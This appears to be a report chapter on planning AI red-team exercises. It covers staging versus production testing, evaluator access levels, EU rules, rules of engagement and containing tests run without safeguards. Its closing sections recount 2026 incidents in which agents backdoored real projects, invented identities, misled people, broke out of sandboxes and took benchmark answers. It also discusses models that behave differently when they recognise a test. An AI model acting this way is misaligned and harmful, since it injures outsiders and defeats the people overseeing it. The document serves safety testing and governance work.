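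Making an attack harmless without changing what it tests can be difficult. If the red team replaces a request for passwords with a request for lunch orders, the classifier will probably let it through because the new request is harmless. It's better to keep the wording and change the consequences. For instance, the assistant could send the original email only to mailboxes the team controls. This doesn't work when the answer itself is dangerous, as with instructions for a weapon, so the team needs a substitute topic. It should first try the substitute in staging and check that the same safeguards respond in the same way.

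The number of repetitions depends on how often the attack worked in staging. If it succeeded with probability p, and production is no different, the chance that all n attempts fail is at most 5 percent when

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

If each attempt is independent and as likely to succeed on the live system as in staging, an attack that worked 40 percent of the time in staging needs six attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. One that worked 10 percent of the time needs 29, which may be enough to get the account banned before the run is finished.

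If the attack works in production, the weakness is real. If it keeps failing, production may be better protected, the harmless version may have been a poor substitute for the original attack, or monitoring may have restricted the testers' account after the second attempt. The team should determine which explanation is correct before closing the finding.

If the team only repeats attacks that succeeded in staging, it can find false alarms but not false passes. In the threshold example, staging blocked all 200 requests, so the team would have had nothing to repeat. The team should therefore also try a few attacks that failed in staging, especially those that came close to succeeding.

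### Live tests in European finance

EU law already requires some financial firms to test on live systems. Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in the text reproduced by Springlex (2022), requires them to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, in which the attackers imitate criminals or states that pose a genuine threat to the firm. The test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions and take place on the live production systems that support them. Only selected firms have to do this, according to the *DORA* page of the FMA, Austria's financial supervisor. The ECB's own framework for these tests, TIBER-EU, predates DORA and dates from May 2018 (ECB, 2025).

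The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Its preamble acknowledges that live testing can crash critical systems or expose data, but justifies the risk on the grounds that ordinary penetration tests, which often examine one system in isolation, don't show how a firm's people, processes and technology would cope with a full attack. The active phase should last at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm manages the test, and the security staff shouldn't know about it, because knowing would make them more alert than usual.

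The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests telling the people concerned in advance and, where necessary, suppressing alerts or excluding the red team from monitoring, since its attacks could flood the logs. Yet it also wants the red team's report to record whether the operator detected successful attacks, which the team can't judge fairly if the alerts were suppressed. Advance notice is sensible when the aim is to find weak filters, but secrecy is better for testing the staff. A planner who wants to do both on the live system should do the secret test first, because the staff can't forget an exercise they have been told about.

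Microsoft also prefers production, but mainly because it wants testers to use the product as real users will, through the real interface as much as possible. Its advice is mostly about harmful content, and a tester who types a few hundred prompts is unlikely to crash the live system. Microsoft also recommends testing the underlying model separately, usually through an API, and testing both the model and the application before and after mitigations are in place. For Bing Chat, Microsoft says experts attacked the base GPT-4 model before the company developed the chatbot, and dozens of people later spent hundreds of hours testing the product.

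Several features of the bank tests would suit AI services. An AI company could tell only a small control team about the test. A long test would give account monitoring time to work, which a two-day exercise wouldn't. The European Commission also allows "leg-ups", in which the control team helps testers who are stuck reach the next stage. If an AI red team can't get past the input classifier, the control team could let it through so that it can still test the monitoring and the staff. After a bank test, attackers and defenders replay the attack together. Doing the same would help an AI company find out why nobody acted on an alert.

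Other features don't carry over so well:

- In a bank, testers can prove their point by reaching a payment system without moving any money. With a chatbot, the dangerous answer may itself be the harm, so there is no equally safe place to stop.
- Three years is far too long between tests of an AI product. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and replaced it with Fable 5.1 in September.
- A public authority follows each stage of a bank's test and validates important decisions. An AI company that runs such a test voluntarily would have to find someone else to do this.
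- Twelve weeks of covert testing can show whether a company responds to an attack, but it's a poor way to estimate how often a filter fails. That takes many attempts under constant conditions, which staging provides much more cheaply.

### One service, several targets

"Production" can mean several targets. The same model may be available through a chat app, an API and other companies' products, each with its own filters and limits. The provider may also give some customers more access than others.

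The version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released to the public in September 2026 refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to offer less restrictive safeguards to more users later. A red team with a public account can learn how well the public safeguards work, but almost nothing about what a vetted user could obtain. For the less restricted version, the most important safeguard may be the vetting. A red team can test it by trying to get an account it isn't entitled to or take over someone else's.

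An attacker can choose the easiest way in, so the results for each level of access need to be considered together:

attacker's effort = the lowest, across all levels, of (effort to get access + effort to get past the safeguards)

Suppose, with invented figures, that anyone can open a public account in minutes but needs 60 hours to get past its filters. Stealing a vetted account takes 20 hours, and getting past its weaker filters takes another two. The public service alone appears to offer 60 hours of protection, but an attacker willing to steal a vetted account needs only 22. Improving the public filters would not slow that attacker.

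Even two public accounts may reach different versions of the live system if the provider is testing a new filter on some users. Testers should therefore record the account type, region and time of each attempt, and the model version if the service reveals it.

### When a result expires

A red team result applies to the configuration the team attacked. Microsoft's *What is AI red teaming?* gives the example of a developer who changes the system prompt, which changes how the model responds. The Japan AI Safety Institute lists other reasons to test again, including new security measures, further training, and changes in the data the system receives. Even an improvement can break something, for example if a new filter slows the service so much that an engineer switches off an older one.

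A company that builds on another company's model has less control, because the provider may update its filters without telling anyone and the customer usually can't inspect them. The customer may be able to stay on a fixed version of the model, but the filters around it may still change. The customer could run a small set of saved attacks every day and investigate any sudden change in the results.

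Few companies can afford a full exercise after each update. Microsoft made this point when it introduced an automated red teaming agent, which uses a language model to write unsafe questions and then disguises them with known techniques. Automated tests are good at detecting when an old weakness has returned but are less likely to discover a new kind of attack, so major changes, such as a new model or tool, still justify bringing back human testers.

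It therefore makes more sense to state what would make a result expire than to give it an expiry date. For the office assistant, the report could state that the result holds until the company changes the model, the system prompt, a classifier threshold or the assistant's permission to send email.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a staging copy with the right settings can give misleading results if the model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. This ability to detect tests is called evaluation awareness. A staging system can contain many clues, such as a company with four employees, mailboxes where nobody replies, and hundreds of documents created on the same afternoon.

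A model that suspects it is being tested might be more careful because it expects someone to check its work, or it might take more liberties because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Testers can't correct for this by adding a safety margin unless they know which effect is stronger. Evaluation awareness may have affected Claude Opus 4.5's results in the arithmetic test described earlier. Similarly, in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, an agent that recognized the simulation might have behaved differently from one that believed it was real.

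Testing in production removes the artificial surroundings, but a strange request can still look like a test. An agent that might do serious damage needs a sealed environment, however artificial it seems. For less dangerous agents, the developer can compare behaviour on ordinary tasks in staging and production. If the office assistant asks for confirmation before 30 percent of its emails in staging but only 10 percent in production, for similar tasks and with the same settings, the staging results probably overstate its caution.

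Where no such comparison is possible, testers can make the simulated setting more or less realistic and see whether the results change. They can also check the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. If a more realistic setting leads to more harmful behaviour, the earlier results understated the risk. Unchanged results are mildly encouraging, but the model may have recognised every version as a test.

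Evaluation awareness matters most for harm that an agent causes unasked, because such harm depends on the model's decisions. It matters much less for tool permissions, because code that stops the assistant from sending email in someone else's name works the same way whether or not the model identifies the exercise as a test.

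## Agreeing access and rules of engagement

Outside testers can attack only what a developer lets them reach, so the terms they accept at the start largely decide what they can conclude. A team with an ordinary account and one week can't say much about what the model would do without its safeguards, however skilled its members are. Before agreeing on a date or a fee, testers should ask for:

- The exact model version, and a helpful-only version if they are to test an unmitigated model.
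- A way to switch the classifiers on and off, and to see what they decided about each attempt.
- The model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer.
- The system prompt, a list of the safeguards and the results of the developer's own tests.
- Enough time and computing power, and an engineer who can tell a broken tool from a refusal.
- A written promise not to sue them or ban them for agreed tests, and terms for publishing the results.

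A developer may have good reasons to refuse some of these requests, and granting several of them would spoil a secret test of the live service. The written agreement should record any refusal, because it limits what the testers can claim afterwards.

### Three levels of access

Developers and testers can mean different things by "full access". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each combining access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

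| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Ask questions and read the answers and chain of thought; use helpful-only versions and earlier snapshots; switch classifiers on and off | The system prompt, the model's tools, the safeguards and how well they perform, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
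| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model, change how it samples its answers, and see token probabilities and classifier decisions | Also tool configurations and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal activity, and test the classifiers directly | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

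AL1 might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. Testers can find obvious weaknesses, and the chain of thought helps them tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But they can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the results depend heavily on their methods.

AL2 is for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't, and token probabilities save a lot of sampling. Suppose a model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. If the interface can score a text that the tester supplies, the tester can instead calculate the probability directly:

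P(answer) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

The result covers only that exact wording, and a model can usually express the same harmful content in many other ways. The method therefore works best for short answers.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 access for the largest jumps in capability, when the release decision depends on the results. AL3 would let testers look inside the network for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, which its outputs may not reveal. The evidence for these methods comes from open-weight models, and as of January 2026, outside evaluators hadn't tried them on closed models.

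More access of one kind only partly makes up for less of another. Token probabilities can save time by reducing the number of samples testers need, but a team with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. In 2025, AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That falls short of the 20-business-day standard even for AL1.

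The labels are too loose for a contract. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three levels but places the system prompt and the full chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, whose *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* acknowledges that there is still no shared working definition of access. An agreement for "AL1 access" could therefore leave the testers without a system prompt they were counting on, so it's safer to list each item.

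### Matching access to the target

An access level describes what testers can see and change, not which safeguards are on, so testers with AL1 access could be working on either a helpful-only model or a fully protected one.

Testers need at least AL1 access to an unmitigated model. If the developer wants to rely on a low score, testers also need AL2 access so they can fine-tune the model, as a serious attacker with the weights would. AL3 is mainly worthwhile when the model may be hiding what it can do.

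When testing a staging system, the most useful information is usually the classifiers' decision on each attempt, an AL2 item. OpenAI gave AISI this information for GPT-5.6. Checking that staging matches production also requires the filter thresholds, an AL3 item. To avoid sharing these, a developer employee could compare the two systems and tell the testers only whether they match.

A test of whether staff notice an attack on the production system requires less access than AL1 provides. An ordinary attacker can't turn off the classifiers, so the testers shouldn't be able to either.

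### Deeper access and the risk of leaks

With shallow access, testers may miss a dangerous ability, or exaggerate one because they had no time to repeat a surprising result. They also have to rely more on what the developer tells them. OpenAI once told METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own results. Such a statement has some value, but METR couldn't check it without seeing those results. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, outsiders may soon struggle to verify claims that people can keep control of frontier models. Apollo earns money from such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is reasonable for models that can recognise a test.

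Developers worry that deeper access will leak their secrets or the model itself. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops and consulted 39 experts in all, then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of their ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts the test |
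|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |

Permission to change the model carries the most risk, and permission only to ask it questions and read its answers carries some of the least. The last row is easy to overlook, but a red team's notes list the attacks that worked, so a tester who is careless with them can do damage without ever accessing the weights.

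Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models and excluded access by regulators. The matrix also has no row for a model without safeguards, which is a bigger problem for planning a red team exercise. Someone who steals a tester's login to a helpful-only model doesn't need to bypass or copy anything, because the model will answer. A planner should therefore treat question-and-answer access to an unmitigated model as high risk, even though it looks like the mildest kind of access.

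Some of the leaks that Hurel and colleagues describe required little skill. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another case, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to the public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Outside testers hold the same kinds of files and logins, although none of these incidents came from a red team exercise.

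How the developer provides access matters at least as much as how deep the access is. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can do some white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Hurel and colleagues add inexpensive controls, such as hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically on the last day of the test, and a checklist for closing any remaining access. With these measures, the case for AL2 is fairly strong, and Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already provide it. The case for AL3 is weaker until someone has tried it on a closed model.

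### What EU rules provide

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator, but not outside testers, the right to demand access. Under Article 92, as adopted in 2024, the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance if the documents it has received aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work and may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its purpose, its deadline and the fines for refusing, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

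The AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models already on the market, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

Outside testers have more to gain from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, as CSET points out. Developers are still legally required to evaluate models with systemic risk, and those that don't sign must prove compliance another way, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

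Signatories to the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model before release. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than an earlier one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. Evaluators should have suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and enough computing power and engineering support. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

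Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release. Evaluators can test the most capable version on the market and the matching version with the fewest safeguards, with the chain of thought where available. Signatories may not train on the inputs and outputs from these tests without the evaluators' permission. They also may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow the signatory's disclosure policy and don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats.

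Under the Code, the developer decides what counts as adequate and chooses the evaluators, though it must publish its selection criteria. Charnock and colleagues argue that their three levels correspond to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. This is their interpretation, as the Code uses these phrases to define "appropriate" and doesn't list access rights for any of them.

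Testers also have to reconcile the Code with ordinary security advice. Hurel and colleagues want developers to log and review test sessions to spot theft, but the Code bars signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an external evaluation without the evaluators' express permission. One compromise is to record who connected, when, and how much they used the system, and to open the contents only after a suspected breach. A test of account monitoring needs wider permission because the monitoring has to process what the testers type.

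### Permission from every owner

The company that runs the office assistant can authorise attacks on its own settings and files. It can't authorise attacks on systems that belong to someone else, and in many countries breaking into a computer without its owner's permission is a crime. A single attack on the assistant may involve several owners:

- The model's developer, whose terms may forbid attempts to get around its refusals and classifiers.
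- The deployer, which is the company that built the assistant and controls its system prompt, documents and permissions.
- The cloud host, which may restrict heavy traffic and attacks on its machines.
- The providers of connected services, such as email, payments and web search.

Each owner needs to give written permission through someone authorized to do so. A message of support from a product manager isn't enough. If an owner refuses or doesn't answer, the team should replace the part they own with a copy or leave it out. For instance, to test whether the assistant obeys instructions planted in a web page, the testers can put the page on a site they own.

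Permission to use a model for another purpose doesn't cover red teaming it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes access for governments, for independent evaluators and for cybersecurity researchers who use models to find weaknesses. A security firm with vetted access to a powerful model may use it to examine its clients' networks, but that access doesn't entitle the firm to attack the model's safeguards.

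An agent with open internet access is the hardest case because nobody can list in advance the owners of every site it might reach. In several tests in 2026, agents attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part. The agreement should therefore name the few outside systems the agent may contact and exclude all others.

### Writing the agreement clause by clause

NIST's Special Publication 800-115, a 2008 guide to security testing, includes a template for rules of engagement. NIST describes these as detailed guidelines and constraints, set before the test, that let the team carry out defined activities without asking for permission each time. The template covers the scope and risks of the test, the people and schedule, the target systems, the permitted methods, incidents, data handling, reporting and signatures. It is still a good starting point, but NIST wrote it for conventional networks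 and software, so several clauses need additions.

The purpose clause should specify the decision the test will inform and how each side may use the results. Otherwise, the developer might train the model on the testers' attacks and then report the improved score as though it came from the original exercise.

A list of network addresses may be enough to identify the target in a conventional test, but not in a test of an AI service, where the same address can lead to a different model from one day to the next. The agreement should list the model version, system prompt, classifiers, tools and permissions, and state what happens if any of them changes. In an experiment that compares safeguards, it's best to freeze them all. On a live service, the developer will need to keep making repairs and should record the time of each change so that testers can separate the results from before and after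 it.

The list of permitted actions should cover the testers' own use of AI. A person might send 200 requests in a day, while an automated attacker could send that many in a minute, so a limit written for people may be meaningless. A ban on copying the model should also cover distillation, in which someone trains another model on its outputs. But testers need to keep enough outputs to support their findings, which a sweeping ban on collecting them could prevent.

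The agreement needs a separate clause on personal data even when nobody intends to collect any, because an assistant can reveal a private document in reply to a harmless question. A sensible default is to adopt the Code's conditions for evaluators, which require them to take only the data they need, not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.

The agreement should specify who may read dangerous outputs, where they are stored and when they are destroyed. The testers could leave the full text in the developer's secure storage and take away only the scores. The agreement should also define how much of an output counts as proof, so that nobody asks for the rest just to be thorough.

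Stop conditions have to work when nobody is watching. An agent that takes an action every ten seconds will take 2,880 actions in an eight-hour night, so a contact who answers email in the morning will respond too late. Each side needs someone who can be reached throughout the test and has the authority to halt it. The agreement should also name who can restart the test, since the person most eager to resume may have caused the problem.

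Deadlines for testers' reports depend partly on the developer's other duties. Under the Code, a signatory has to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning about the model's role, and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. If testers wait until their final report to disclose an accident, the developer could start dealing with it weeks late. The agreement should also set a date for fixing weaknesses and reserve time and money for a second test.

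The clauses differ a good deal between the main targets:

| Clause | Unmitigated model | Staging system | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure what the model can do | Find and compare weak safeguards | See whether the whole service stops an attack |
| Target | Model version, remaining refusals, tools and budget | Every setting, and known differences from production | The live service, by date, region and account type |
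| Permission | Developer and host | Developer, deployer and host | Everyone whose systems the attack touches |
| Permitted actions | Harmful requests on listed topics; fine-tuning if agreed | Nearly any attack, including deletion and overload | Attacks from named accounts, within a daily limit |
| Forbidden actions | Copying the weights; using the model for anything else | Crossing from the copy into production | Harming users, slowing the service, using other people's accounts |
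| Personal data | None | Invented records only | Testers who meet real data stop, report it and delete it |
| Dangerous outputs | Expected; restricted storage and few readers | Possible; the same storage | Harmless substitutes where possible |
| Defenders | Everyone who guards the environment knows | Staff know | Only a small control team knows, if the test covers staff |
| Changes | A new version starts a new test | None during a comparison | Normal updates continue, with a record of each |
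| Reasons to stop | Contact with an outside system, or a lost login | Contact with production or real data | Harm to a user, a slow service, or a real attack |
| Reporting and fixes | Severe abilities within hours, to a few named people | Weaknesses in batches, then a second test | Severe weaknesses within hours, then a second test |
| Publication | Scores and conditions, without dangerous answers | Findings once the developer has fixed production too | Findings after the fix or an agreed deadline |

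### Sample rules for a production test

These rules are for a fictional company that wants to test its live office assistant and its security staff:

1. The test asks whether an employee with an ordinary account can make the assistant send an email, in the finance director's name, that requests passwords. It also asks whether security staff would stop the employee.
2. The target is the live assistant from 2 to 27 November 2026. Engineers may update it as usual, and the control team records every change.
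3. Testing starts only after the company, the model's developer, the cloud host and the email provider have all signed.
4. Testers may use four named accounts and send up to 300 requests a day, in total. They may plant instructions only in documents they created.
5. Testers may not use other accounts, contact employees, open anyone's mailbox or try to overload the service.
6. The mail server sends every message from the four accounts to mailboxes the testers own, whatever address the assistant chose.
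7. Testers who see personal data stop reading, tell the control team within an hour and delete their copy when it confirms.
8. Only the control team (the head of security, a lawyer and a mail engineer) knows about the test. Before shutting down the service or contacting the authorities, the incident manager calls a duty number and learns whether the suspicious account belongs to a tester.
9. Testing stops if a message reaches a real employee, if the assistant's response time doubles, if either side asks, or if the duty number goes unanswered for 15 minutes. Only the control team may restart it.
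10. Testers report a successful attack within four hours and deliver a draft report within ten business days. They test the fix before the end of January.
11. Testers may publish 30 business days after the draft. The company may remove personal data and the exact text of working attacks, but not findings.

The control team includes the mail engineer to set up the redirection in rule 6. The redirection has to take effect after the assistant's own safeguards, or the company would be testing a different system. The model developer's monitoring might also detect the attack. If the company wants to include that monitoring in the test, whoever signs for the developer must keep the test secret from the people who review accounts.

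### Rules for people and instructions for agents

An agent can't sign the rules and be held to them as a person can, so the agreement should make the team that runs an agent responsible for everything it does, whether the agent is the target or a tool the testers use to attack the target. An agent may also misread or ignore a boundary in its prompt, so technical limits must back up any boundary that matters.

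A tester who leaves the agreed scope has broken the agreement. If an agent under test leaves it against instructions, that is a finding about the agent, and the team may also have an accident to report. Treating such an incident only as misconduct by the testers could discourage them from recording it.

The instructions given to the agent can also change the result. A capability test should state the boundaries clearly, because an agent that wastes hours on forbidden machines or refuses for lack of permission will look weaker than it is. If the test is whether the agent stays within an ordinary task, a long list of prohibitions would be unrealistic if customers never write one. The team can run both versions. If the agent goes outside its task in 12 of 100 runs with ordinary instructions and 3 of 100 with an explicit boundary, the boundary appears to help but can't be the only protection.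 The agreement should include the exact wording of the instructions so that nobody has to reconstruct it later.

### Who decides what to publish

A developer has legitimate reasons to review a report before publication, since it might contain a working attack, a customer's data or a trade secret. But the developer also has an interest in hiding a bad result, and testers who hope to be invited back may soften their conclusions without being asked.

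The European Commission's Code limits how long a signatory's disclosure policy can delay publication by evaluators who test a model after release. The limit is 30 business days (six weeks) from the day the signatory learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is a large part of the life of a model like Fable 5.

The Code gives less protection to evaluators who test a model before release. Signatories include the available external reports in what they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements permit, and must let evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. But the 30-business-day limit appears only in the section on post-release testing, so an evaluator who signs a broad confidentiality agreement before launch may have no clear date for publishing.

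Publication terms are easier to agree on before anyone knows the results. The terms could give the developer the right to remove listed kinds of information by a fixed date, and name an outsider to settle disputes. Even if the details stay secret, the testers should be free to publish which target they attacked, how long they had, what access the developer refused, and whether it removed anything from the report. Their payment shouldn't depend on their conclusions or on the developer's approval of the text.

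Extending a fixed deadline is sometimes reasonable. For example, if a universal jailbreak works on several companies' models and one of them needs longer to fix it, publishing on time could put the other companies' users at risk too. The developer should have to give a reason for the extension and a new date, and the testers should be able to disclose the delay.

### Surprise and safety

Staff who don't know about a test may mistake it for a real attack and shut down the service, call the police or spend the night rebuilding a server that was never compromised. But if they have heard rumours of a test, they may dismiss a real intruder as one of the testers.

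The duty number in the sample rules is a compromise. Staff can investigate and suspend a suspicious account without calling, so the company still learns whether they would. They have to call only before taking a step that is expensive or hard to reverse. The control team should answer only about the account in question, because a full list of the testers' accounts would remove the surprise from the rest of the exercise.

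Because of the call, the company won't find out how well its staff would have carried out the shutdown. It could practise the shutdown separately in staging, with everyone informed. If the control team can't tell the testers' activity from a real attack within a few minutes, it should stop the exercise and tell the staff, even if that wastes weeks of preparation.

Surprise has little value in a test of an unmitigated model, because the aim is to measure the model, not the people who guard it. Everyone who might have to cut off the model's access should know when the test is running, what normal activity looks like and whom to call.

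## Containing tests in which safeguards are switched off

The safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful help can also stop an agent from harming outsiders. A classifier that blocks a request for malicious code may also block an agent that starts writing some on its own initiative. Testers who switch the classifier off to measure what the model can do also lose this protection against the agent's own actions. They may also have given the agent attack tools, a difficult goal and many hours to work unattended. The test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would have blocked.

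Containing these tests gets harder as models improve, because the models most worth testing without safeguards are also the most likely to escape the test environment. In the summer of 2026, agents took harmful action against real people or organisations during tests by AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### AISI's incident in July 2026

AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to carry out an attack in many steps. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a capable human attacker would. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but there were very few barriers between the agents and systems outside AISI.

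In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. AISI's totals imply this split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs went out of bounds, compared with 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But AISI doesn't present them as a comparison, and The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that the two models may not have faced the same conditions. The runs also affected each other, because one agent left a login token in public and agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol agent, found and used it. Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. The figures are therefore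 good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way, but they don't reliably estimate how often it would.

In the most serious case, an agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project had nothing to do with the test. The agent had wrongly concluded that the project's software would reach a machine inside the range, because some names happened to match. It invented identities, used one to vouch for the other, and sent files and messages to real people.

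A student at the University of Texas at Dallas noticed the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the student didn't know he was arguing with AI agents, and their replies made him doubt his conclusion until he tested the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

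Several faults in the design contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the task prompt made the task seem unsolvable within the intended scope. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions. This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

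AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough. The Hacker News reports that work on limiting agents to approved sites had been waiting since April while AISI built harder ranges. AISI already had finer network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where the agents' task was to attack systems and the classifiers were off.

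On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models. However, the behaviour had started up to three days before the alert, and nobody had been watching the evaluation itself.

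AISI asks readers to interpret the incident cautiously. It saw a few events under very specific conditions, in configurations the public can't use, and it can't say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It was also unsure whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The transcripts contained evidence for and against this, and AISI's first analysis relied on possibly inaccurate summaries of the model's reasoning.

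### Permitted access, accidental access and breakout

AISI's agents never tried to break out of their test environment, and didn't need to, because AISI had permitted internet access. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. These incidents were accidental. Anthropic blamed misconfigured external test environments and paused those evaluations, according to The Indian Express. In one run, Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour.

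The same outside firm, Irregular, had also run a test for OpenAI. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recounts that the instructions said OpenAI's model had no internet access when it did. The fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and the model attacked the real website. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one issue in a single evaluation scenario.

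OpenAI was running an internal cyber benchmark without its usual safeguards because it expected the sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain the models. The models used a previously unknown flaw in a service in the sandbox to reach the internet. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took solutions to the benchmark. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible.

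These incidents call for different remedies:

| Access | Incident | Fault in the set-up | A check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted | AISI's cyber ranges | Agents could do almost anything on the internet | Asking what the agents needed and allowing only that |
| Accidental | Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests with Irregular | A supposedly isolated environment had a connection | Trying to reach an outside address from inside before each run |
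| Breakout | OpenAI's benchmark and Hugging Face | A service within the agents' reach had an unknown flaw | Removing the service, or adding a second barrier behind it |

Some cases fall between these categories. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training by exploiting a misconfiguration. The misconfiguration was accidental, but the model still had to find and exploit it.

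Anthropic's three incidents work out to about one in 47,000 runs, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. These rates aren't comparable, because AISI counted attempts and Anthropic counted successful intrusions. All of AISI's agents also had internet access, while many of Anthropic's runs may have had none. If only 300 of Anthropic's runs had gone through the faulty environment, for instance, three incidents would be a rate of 1 percent.

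Working out the right denominator requires a record of how the testers configured each run. SC Media's commentary argues that customers should insist on these records, so that an evaluator who finds a fault three months later can tell them which of their tests it affected. Without them, customers can't tell which results to discard.

### Why instructions aren't enough

Telling the agent to leave real people alone would be simple, but it may not work. AISI tested a similar measure on Mythos 5 after the incident. It gave the model a summary of the work so far and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express. When researchers asked the model whether attacking would be harmful, its answer was often yes, but it attacked anyway.

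Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays from a particular point in the transcript. For three other models under similar conditions, the figure was between 0 and 13 percent. The difference is large, but 83 percent isn't the chance that a new run would end in an attack. That chance is

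P(attack) = P(run reaches that point) × P(attack, given that it does) + P(attack by some other route)

If one run in 50 reached that point, the first term would be only 1.7 percent. The replays are more useful for finding out what changes the model's decision at that point. Telling the model the truth about the target apparently didn't change its decision.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) warns organisations not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers tests in which agents can run code or use credentials and networks, and tests of models with reduced safeguards, but not production systems. AISI's results with Mythos 5 strongly support the warning, at least for that model.

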